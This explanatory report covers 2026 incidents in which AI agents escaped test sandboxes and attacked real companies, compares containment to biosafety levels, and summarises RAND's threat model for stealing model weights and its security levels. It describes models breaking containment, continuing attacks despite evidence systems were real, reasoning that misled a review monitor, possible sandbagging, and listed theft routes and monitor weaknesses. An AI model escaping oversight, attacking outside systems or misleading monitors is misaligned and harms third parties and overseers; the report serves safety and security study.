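- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Anthropic halted all hacking tests on July 23. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By August 31, the tests and most of the training had resumed under new rules.

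The same post mentions a case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

### What failed at the site, and what failed in the model

| Case | Problem at the site | Problem with the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolation depended on a shared service with unknown flaws; monitors of written reasoning were off | Agents broke out, worked together and attacked an outside company |
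| Anthropic's partner | Internet connection left open by mistake | Models attacked real systems, in some runs despite clear signs that they were real |
| UK AI Security Institute | Internet access was deliberate | Model took unauthorized actions |

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to the site. It argued that they were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

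Its new view is based on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of its reruns.

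Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The same faulty setup therefore produces very different amounts of harm with different models. (The newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so their behavior on the real internet could differ.)

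Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. This is compatible with its new view that Claude attacked real companies because of its training, since Claude still needed the open connection to reach them.

### Do models come in degrees of danger?

AI models, like germs, differ in how dangerous they are. But biologists assign a germ to a risk group based on the germ alone, while a model's danger depends heavily on the software around it. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that adding the standing instructions and control software that ChatGPT uses could lower the rate more than a hundredfold.

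Biosafety levels avoid this problem by grading activities, so work with tuberculosis can fall under either of two levels depending on what is being done. An AI grade could likewise apply to an activity, such as a hacking test with the safeguards off.

The grade should probably also depend on how many agents run at once. METR found that the agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so a site that can contain one agent may not be able to contain a thousand. NIH similarly takes scale into account, with extra rules for cultures above 10 liters.

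### Can anyone assess the danger before work begins?

A technician who is about to grow tuberculosis bacteria can look up how they spread and which drugs kill them, but the developer of a new model has to measure its abilities during and after training, and taking those measurements can be the most dangerous part of the work. At OpenAI the trouble began earlier, when agents exchanged forbidden messages during training.

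Tests can also miss a danger. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that its models would behave this badly. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Unlike a bacterium, a model may also underperform on purpose or behave deceptively during a test, a problem that *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) raises.

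The best reply is that biologists handle unknown germs too. They assume the worst, so they study unfamiliar relatives of the deadliest viruses at BSL-4. A developer could likewise treat each new model as somewhat more dangerous than the last until tests show otherwise. Anthropic did something like this when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

This reply supports only a weaker form of the premise. A developer can choose a cautious level before training starts and reassess the model as it learns, but it can't know the right level in advance. Even a cautious level may be too low. OpenAI says that it based its controls on its understanding of the threat at the time, and its agents turned out to be better at finding flaws than those controls were designed to handle.

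### Does containment work?

At Anthropic's partner, closing the connection would have been enough. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it was sealed, but agents still got out. OpenAI concludes that a site needs several independent barriers, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

Monitoring is the second barrier. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior, but one of its tools for reviewing transcripts afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. The comparison with biosafety fails here, since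 a pathogen can't produce reasoning that misleads a monitor.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, as OpenAI's decision on June 27 shows. A company's announced safeguards may not cover all its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' chats for eleven months, a gap that Anthropic itself disclosed.

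It is hard to say whether containment is worth the cost, since OpenAI mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Cutting off internet access during a hacking test seems a small burden compared with a break-in at another company, though Anthropic points out that it makes the test less realistic. Doing the same for all training would be a much greater burden, because many tasks require agents to browse the web or install software.

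### Models are easy to copy, and companies sell them

An escaped germ can multiply, but it mutates as it spreads, and the outbreak may die out or respond to treatment. Copied weights don't change, so every copy works as well as the original, and the developer can't recall copies that other people hold.

Even copies inside the company can be hard to find. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family. Six days later they found another version, which few people used, and shut that down too. In Anthropic's July incidents, no model copied itself outside the company.

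Containment should be stricter because a leak is permanent, so this difference supports the comparison more than it weakens it. A more serious objection is that developers sell their models. A biology laboratory wants to keep its dangerous germs inside forever, while an AI company usually trains a model to give millions of people access to it. Containment before release can look pointless if the same model goes on sale a month later.

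The comparison can hold even though AI companies sell their models to the public, because laboratories also release weakened germs, such as the live virus in the measles vaccine, while keeping the dangerous strains inside. An AI company can likewise sell a model with safeguards and keep the version without them in-house. The public was already using GPT-5.6 Sol at the time of the attack, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes about 5% of the agents' activity to that model. But those agents ran with reduced safeguards, a setup that paying customers do not get.

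The vaccine comparison works less well for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI expects such models to reach comparable abilities soon. If OpenAI is right, containing one company's models gives everyone else some time to fix their software but does not remove the danger.

### Who gets hurt, and who finds out?

Biologists can be infected by the pathogens they study, which gives them a reason to be careful, but the 2026 incidents mostly harmed outsiders such as Hugging Face. The Cloud Security Alliance prefers to compare AI agents to a small chemical plant, whose accidents can affect people who never agreed to the risk. It applies the comparison to any organization that gives agents passwords and network access, not just to AI labs.

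Developers do lose something when their agents cause damage. OpenAI had an outage, a compromised research cluster and weeks of delay. Self-interest doesn't make biologists reliably careful either, since staff errors contributed to most of the laboratory incidents in the worldwide count described earlier. The difference in incentives mainly strengthens the case for outside pressure. GovAI wants insurers, grant-makers and investors to consider biosafety standards when deciding whom to insure or fund. They could likewise ask AI developers about containment.

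A laboratory that holds select agents must report any release and admit government inspectors. AI companies found out about their incidents much more haphazardly. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter that Anthropic did not begin its review until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. By the time the review began, the earliest of the initially disclosed incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and a January incident that Anthropic disclosed later had gone unnoticed for about seven. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything either.

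Public records of AI incidents depend on what companies disclose. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, dates the incidents from April to July because Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed the one from January. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

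Biosafety could still be the right model for AI. The binding rules on possessing and using select agents came only after the anthrax letters of 2001, and AI regulation may be at an earlier stage. But a scheme that copied the four biosafety levels without the inspectors and the duty to report would lack much of what makes them credible.

### Would a facility grade have prevented the incidents?

A grade for protection against theft would have made little difference, because the incidents did not start with a theft. Anthropic's own security rating would not have helped either, because the exercises ran on a partner's system, and Anthropic admits that its effort to strengthen security that spring overlooked outside testers. A useful grade would have to apply to the place where the test runs, whoever owns it.

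If such a grade had required outward containment (barriers that keep a model in) and a check of those barriers before every run, it would very likely have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, because the check would have found the open connection. Anthropic now asks outside testers to carry out this check. They should also state the limits of each exercise as instructions, monitor it live, and confirm that the task has a solution.

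The last of these rules might also have helped at OpenAI. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

A check of the sandbox would probably not have helped OpenAI, because an inspector would have been unlikely to find unknown flaws. A stop condition would have been more likely to help. If the grade had required OpenAI to halt all similar tests after a breach of containment until an independent reviewer had examined the cause, work could have stopped in late May, or on July 5 at the latest, before the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. The reviewer would still have had to recognize what the message board meant, which the managers in charge of the response did not.

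A containment grade for the UK institute's test could have either banned live internet access or required a person to watch the run and stop it if necessary, but no grade would have made Mythos 5 behave better. Safer behavior has to come from training, so containment mainly limits the damage when training fails.

Nobody has yet written a tested standard for outward containment. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* finds no evaluated procedure for testing highly capable models with their safeguards changed. It recommends that each site state which tools, permissions and outbound connections an agent has, and give a measured or justified limit on the chance of escape. Company policies have been much vaguer than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50% for how precisely it defined containment, because its policy described the ASL-3 measures mostly as goals and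 examples.

An inspector can check the airflow in a BSL-3 laboratory with a gauge. The nearest equivalent for a sandbox is to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do. If the model fails, the tester learns only that this model could not get out in the time allowed, and has to repeat the test for the next model.

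## Who could steal model weights, and by what routes?

To steal a model's weights, a thief has to get in, reach them and copy them. This differs from the 2026 incidents, in which models got out of the places meant to hold them. Of all an AI company's secrets, security researchers worry most about the weights because a single file holds the result of nearly everything the company spent on a model.

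RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, set out a model of this threat that later standards still use. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wanted to build a similar model from scratch would also need the training data and a team with the right skills. A thief needs only enough hardware to run the model and a description of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for:

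$78,000,000 ÷ $0.005 × 1,000 ≈ 15.6 trillion tokens

That is about 12 trillion words. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, says the true saving is probably larger, because training costs leave out talent and infrastructure.

A developer also cannot see how a thief uses a stolen copy of its model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do this partly because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees.

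RAND also had a practical reason for concentrating on weights. The file is so large that a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy, and few employees need access to all of it. A model's architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it.

### Does theft matter if rivals soon catch up?

A criminal who wants a model without safeguards has little reason to break into a lab, because anyone can download open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. Moonshot concedes that its open-weight model Kimi K3 is behind the top American models overall, but CBS News reports the company's claim that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

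The objection is right that secrecy doesn't last. RAND itself sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public. What protection buys is time, so its value depends on how much a few months matter. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have made each unit of it go about three times as far. Together these multiply "effective compute" by 15 a year, so a three-month lead is worth:

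15^(3/12) ≈ 2

The leader's model has about twice as much effective compute. If progress were twice as fast, the same three-month lag would mean a factor of about 4. The gap in ability can therefore widen even if the lag in months stays constant.

The delay is most useful when a new model can do something dangerous that no public model can, and when other people use the delay to prepare, for example by repairing flaws in their software. It is much less useful when the model only matches those people can already download.

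Rivals may also catch up partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions speculation that distillation explains the rapid gains of DeepSeek and Kimi K3. If so, rivals' short lag is partly a result of weak protection, which makes it a poor argument against strengthening that protection.

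### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
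| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so one spy agency could mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that each of the leading cyber powers can conduct more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that these states care about most.

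The budgets cover only the operation itself, so they understate what states can do. A state already has hacking tools, ways to intercept communications and legal cover for its agents, so another attack may cost it little. RAND also assumes the state is foreign. A company would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government were willing to operate against it at home.

### 38 routes in nine categories

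RAND lists 38 "attack vectors", or routes that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems of some kind. The number in brackets shows how many routes each category contains.

- Running unauthorized code (4): the attacker uses a software flaw to make the company's computers obey.
- Compromising credentials (4): the attacker gets hold of a password or other proof of identity, often by deceiving an employee.
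- Undermining access control (4): the attacker defeats the system that decides who may enter.
- Bypassing the main security system (3): the attacker finds a way around it, such as a copy of the weights that the company protects less well.
- AI-specific attacks (5): the attacker exploits the software used to build and run models, or reconstructs a model from its answers.
- Difficult access to data or networks (3): the attacker eavesdrops, picks up signals that equipment gives off, or reaches a network with no outside connection.
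- Physical access (7): the attacker gets to the equipment in person, by stealth or by force.
- Supply chain attacks (3): the attacker goes through a supplier of equipment, software or services.
- Human intelligence (5): the attacker bribes, blackmails or plants a person inside the company.

A company that is strong in one category can still lose its weights through another. For example, training checkpoints are extra copies, as are any models that researchers keep on laptops, and partners may hold copies too. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft. A thief could therefore have targeted either company.

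### How feasible are these routes?

RAND scored each route from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker, and each score represents a range of probabilities. The table shows those ranges for eight of the routes.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
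| Reaching a less protected copy | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribery | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Planting a job candidate | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Crossing an air gap | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Distilling the model | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

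No route in RAND's full list gives amateurs (OC1) a better than 60% chance of success. Two routes do for OC2 attackers, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. Nine routes get the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 but a higher score for at least one class of state operation, OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text gives the number as eight). A company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore those routes.

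These figures come from expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government, showed experts its draft scores, and held workshops where the experts could challenge the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They largely agreed about the weaker attackers and disagreed much more about state attackers. Most agreed that nobody could be very sure about the AI-specific routes.

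The percentages are not the chance that someone steals the weights. They describe one operation against an average technology company with basic security, and "success" means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights. If a theft requires three independent steps, each with a 70% chance, the whole operation succeeds about a third of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

If five independent operations each had a 34% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 87% (1 − 0.66⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, because both the company and the attacker may learn from a failed attack. The scores are more useful for comparing attackers than for predicting thefts.

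RAND suspects that it underestimated the threat, because most state attacks that its national security experts knew about had never become public.

### Insiders

An insider may have no more money or hacking skill than an amateur, but already has a badge, a password and some idea of where the company keeps copies of the weights. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal gangs because defending well against either takes a similar investment, although the measures needed overlap only partly.

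Some insiders act out of greed or resentment, while others give in to blackmail. States can also get their own people hired, which RAND considers unlikely to work for gangs but very likely to work in an OC5 operation. The experts disagreed about much else at this level, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Anthropic nonetheless removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop.

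The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose that each of them has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year (an invented figure, since nobody has published a reliable one):

chance of at least one misuse = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance is about 2% a year with 20 people and about 63% with 1,000. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

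### What have thieves taken so far?

The clearest court case is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer in Thiergart's example. While working for Google in 2022 and 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, and he secretly had ties to two technology companies in China. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, but it did not include model weights. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make him appear present while he was in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

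The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology, and had taken details of its designs. The break-in happened in early 2023. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

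xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential files shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI too the next month. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI, with permission to file an amended version, because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

Weights have leaked as well. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. In both cases the weights came from people or organizations that the developer had trusted with a copy, so no break-in was needed.

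No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a company may not notice one or, as the OpenAI case shows, may not disclose a break-in it has discovered.

Distillation is the best-documented way to take value from closed models, although it doesn't copy the weights. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that six Chinese companies had used it on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China has rejected such claims. Tom's Hardware reports that some foreign buyers also purchase records of other people's conversations with the models, which is hard to stop because the conversations come from legitimate accounts.

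If the agencies are right, RAND's 2024 scores for distillation look low. RAND had warned that distillation was among the routes that could change quickly. The scores also concern the theft or imitation of a whole model, whereas a company that trains on Claude's answers may get a useful but weaker one.

### Why is know-how harder to protect?

The Google and OpenAI cases both involved what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

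A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its research insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of its researchers, many of whom need those insights to do their jobs. Insights can also be very short. Copying a one-terabyte model at one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, which gives a monitoring system time to react. Copying a two-page description of a training method would take well under a thousandth of a second, and a researcher could just remember it. Experts at the RAND workshop thought that even some of the most important ideas in AI could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

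The study finds 44 attack vectors for insights, in the same nine categories. Most come from the 2024 list, but six are new. Five of these involve watching people or their screens, listening to them, drawing them out in conversation, or learning from former employees. In the sixth, an attacker tampers with training data so that a model later reveals secrets. The company's own AI tools can also leak insights. For example, a coding assistant with broad access might show an employee work she isn't supposed to see.

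Several routes looked feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes depend more on the company's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people know everything, but researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

Fewer thieves can use a stolen training method than stolen weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a stolen model at once, but a training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal gang would probably have to sell the method, while a rival company or state with these resources can use it in every model it builds afterward, long after a stolen model would be out of date.

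The findings rest on only 20 experts, who judged each route feasible or not. RAND then converted their answers to a five-point scale. The experts met in May 2025, more than a year before the study came out, so their answers don't reflect the hacking abilities that AI agents showed in 2026.

### How does AI change who can attack?

RAND's classes depend on how many skilled people work on an operation and for how long, and AI agents can now do some of that work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives the difficulty of assembling enough experts as one reason cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects. An amateur with capable agents might be able to mount an operation that RAND would class as OC3.

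Criminals are already trying to use AI agents to run cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI model. Hackers told it to find targets, break into them, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. Symantec's researchers found none of the techniques new but said that combining them in one agent lowered the skill needed for a broad campaign. The decoy never carried out the instructions, so the case shows what the hackers wanted but not how well the attacks would have worked. The hackers were also trying to use someone else's model at the owner's expense, which is cheaper than stealing weights.

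The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of what agents can do, because the agents got out through flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. In 2024, RAND estimated that an amateur had at most a 20% chance of finding and using an unknown flaw, and a lone professional at most 40%. Those estimates are probably too low for anyone who has agents this capable. That group is small for now, because an unreleased model with reduced safeguards carried out most of the attack.

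AI will probably help attackers less with routes that need a person on site. OC5 attackers have a better than 60% chance of success on 16 routes where OC3 attackers do not, and seven of those involve physical access to equipment or working through company insiders. An AI agent can write a convincing message to an employee, but it can't take a job at the data center or walk past a guard. AI will therefore probably narrow the gap between amateurs and criminal gangs more than the gap between gangs and the most capable states, which will have AI agents of their own.

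Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, if their models are as good as the attacker's. A developer can give trusted partners an advantage by reserving its best hacking model for them, but that advantage lasts only while the weights stay secret. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model to break into other companies.

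## What do Security Levels 1 to 4 require, and where do developers stand?

RAND matches its five classes of attacker with five Security Levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most lone professionals, as well as skilled groups that aren't trying very hard. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and SL4 most of the routine operations of the leading cyber powers. (SL5 is for the few operations those states care about most, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have drafted a separate standard for it.)

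A company's security level depends on which attackers it can stop, so it reaches SL3 only if it can stop a criminal gang. As a benchmark for each level, RAND lists the measures that its experts estimate a system would need at minimum. RAND does not call these lists a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company could reach a level by other means, or it could adopt every measure and still fall short because, for example, someone left a copy of the weights on a forgotten server.

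Many general security frameworks let each organization set its own requirements instead of defining fixed levels. RAND considers this reasonable when a company risks mainly its own money. It works less well when a theft could harm the public, because two companies may mean very different things by "secure". However, a fixed list of requirements may lead staff to focus on the list instead of the company's actual weaknesses.

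The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on details at SL3. At the top of the scale, some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The lists of measures for the lower levels therefore deserve more trust.

### What each level adds

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table gives examples from the benchmarks.

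| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Mostly on standard cloud servers; 128-bit encryption | Only on servers, never on laptops; 256-bit encryption | A few central locations; dedicated machines | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| Access | Relevant groups of employees; password plus a code | The relevant development team; physical security keys | Approval by more than one person; no direct reading of the weights | Specialized hardware at every outside connection |
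| Software | Updates within two weeks | Updates within 7 days on personal devices, 21 on production systems | Inventory of all software; very little outside code near the weights | Approved programs only; stripped-down devices |
| Hardware | Recent processors with built-in protections | Tracking of every device on the network | Security-minded choice of suppliers | Audits of the code inside devices; confidential computing |
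| Staff | Training for new hires | Regular training; fake phishing emails | Insider threat program | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors |
| Monitoring and testing | Access log; yearly internal review | Logs that nobody can edit; outside testers; responders on call day and night | Alarms for unusual behavior; decoys; elite outside testers | Hardware protection for logs; practice thefts of the weights |
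| Physical security | The cloud provider's guards | Guards, office cameras, visitor log | Two locked doors or checkpoints; frequent sweeps for intruders | More guards; no other devices near the weights |

A company can meet much of SL1 by using a reputable cloud provider and turning on the usual protections. Its security team may be one person. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy standard products, because homemade security tools are likely to add more flaws than they fix.

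SL2 requires applying ordinary good security practice everywhere. It does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

At SL3, the company has to assume the attacker already has some advantage. The attacker may be an employee, know of a flaw nobody else has found, or have studied the system longer than the people who built it. The company therefore needs two independent layers of security. It also has to secure its suppliers, including the companies that supply its air conditioners.

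SL4 requires four independent layers of defense because a state may know of many flaws that the company doesn't. At the most critical points, the company can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware, which may mean setting up its data centers differently. The security team needs experience with state attackers and the authority to overrule colleagues who want a shortcut.

An attacker with a 50% chance of beating each layer has a 25% chance of getting through two independent layers and about a 6% chance of getting through four. But if one administrator's account can switch off all four, the company effectively has a single layer.

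### How the main measures work

Every copy of the weights is another target. At SL2, researchers may copy the weights to another server if the copy meets the same rules, so the security team has to block or search for copies that don't. At SL3, employees can no longer make their own copies, but the company will still need several because models run in different settings. RAND considers five: training, research, internal use, public service and other organizations' own sites.

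Under two-person approval, nobody can access the weights until a colleague agrees. If one employee in 1,000 would misuse access, the chance that both the requester and the approver would do so is one in a million, assuming they act independently. A hacker with one stolen account would also need a second person's approval.

The approver has to pay attention, though. Anthropic found that when employees checked the commands its coding agent wanted to run, their review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. This was probably because almost every command was harmless and people had stopped being careful. Someone who approves dozens of legitimate requests a week may also stop being careful.

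A narrow interface is a program that lets people use the weights without reading the file. It might only accept a prompt and return the answer. At SL3, the security team has to certify that it is hard to extract the weights through each such program. A small program helps because it has less room for flaws.

Limits on outgoing data make theft slow. The time a thief needs is:

time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

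If a research site limits outgoing data to 10 kilobytes per second, copying a one-terabyte model out would take about three years, by which time the model would be out of date. SL4 requires the limit to be built into hardware so that an attacker who controls the software cannot remove it.

A public service has to send out much more data. If it produces a million tokens per second at about 4 bytes each, its limit must be at least about 4 megabytes per second. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers could copy the same model in less than three days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Going by these figures, limits seem to suit a research site much better than a busy public service.

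Decoy weights are fake files that look valuable. No legitimate job uses them, so the security team can treat any attempt to open one as a probable break-in. They work best against outsiders exploring the network, since an insider may know which files are real.

In adversarial testing, the company pays people to attack it. At SL2, an accredited outside firm does this. At SL3, an elite team does it with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team also poses as insiders and tries to enter the building. SL4 adds repeated attempts to steal the weights, by hand and with automated tools. A successful test theft shows the company which gap to close.

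### One experiment at an SL2 site and an SL4 site

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a protected model on 10,000 new examples, then record one gigabyte of its internal signals while it answers questions. The example below applies RAND's measures to her request, but the working times are invented.

At the SL2 site, she is on the development team and already has access. She connects from home over an encrypted link, touches her security key and copies the weights to a research server that meets the rules. She adds a well-known software package, runs her code, finds a mistake and tries again. The recordings go to her laptop. If the security steps take five minutes each round and she needs five rounds, she loses 25 minutes.

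These steps would stop a thief who had only her password. They might not stop one who had taken over her laptop while she was logged in or hidden malicious code in the software package. The server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the thief could read them there and send them out. The log would record that she had opened the weights, but she does this every week. SL2 does not require a limit on outgoing data, so the company would depend on someone noticing a large transfer within a few hours.

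At the SL4 site, the researcher cannot copy the weights or run whatever code she likes near them. She first tests her code on a small, unprotected model, where she finds most of her mistakes. Then she uses a stripped-down computer to submit the code, the examples and a description of the results she wants. A colleague approves the request and a security reviewer reads the code. If she needs a software package that isn't on the approved list, she has to wait or do without it.

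The job runs on isolated machines. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so even the machine's operator cannot read them. Data leaves the site at 10 kilobytes per second, and her recordings would take 28 hours to transfer, so she has them analyzed on site and requests only a few pages of numbers, which are reviewed before they reach her.

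If approval and review take four working hours a round, she loses 20 hours over five rounds, or two and a half working days. But a thief who controlled her account would need to deceive her colleague, get malicious code past the reviewer and send a terabyte over a connection so slow that the transfer would take three years. A state might still succeed by recruiting insiders or finding a flaw in the protected hardware.

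The company could recover some of the lost time by approving a range of routine experiments in advance. RAND thinks that well-designed interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity, though its experts differed widely on the cost of the SL4 measures.

Confidential computing was the measure they agreed on most. They considered it feasible in the near term, but as of mid-2024 RAND did not think it was ready for everyday use.

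### What Anthropic says it has done

Anthropic has published fairly detailed claims about its own security, leaving out information that might help an attacker. In October 2024, it published a non-binding plan for ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards. Employees would get temporary access to weights only after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval, and most research tools would not access the weights directly. The plan also included fake weights, sweeps for hidden listening devices and simulated attacks by insiders.

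In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic listed ten controls that protected the weights of its ASL-3 models:

- limits on the rate at which data can leave sensitive systems
- approval by a second employee for access to weights
- a block on unapproved software on employees' devices
- physical security keys for logging in
- access only from approved devices that Anthropic manages
- a block on saving weights outside the protected area
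- a new login every hour for accounts with special privileges
- separation between more and less sensitive networks
- central monitoring with automatic alarms
- rejection of sensitive requests from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials

Some of Anthropic's measures go beyond SL3. RAND's benchmarks introduce limits on outgoing data and strict lists of approved software only at SL4. However, RAND wants hardware to enforce the data limit, while Anthropic describes its own limit as a network restriction.

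However, ASL-3 covers fewer kinds of attackers than SL3, despite the matching number. Anthropic excludes state programs that specifically target it, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 must protect against insiders as well as gangs.

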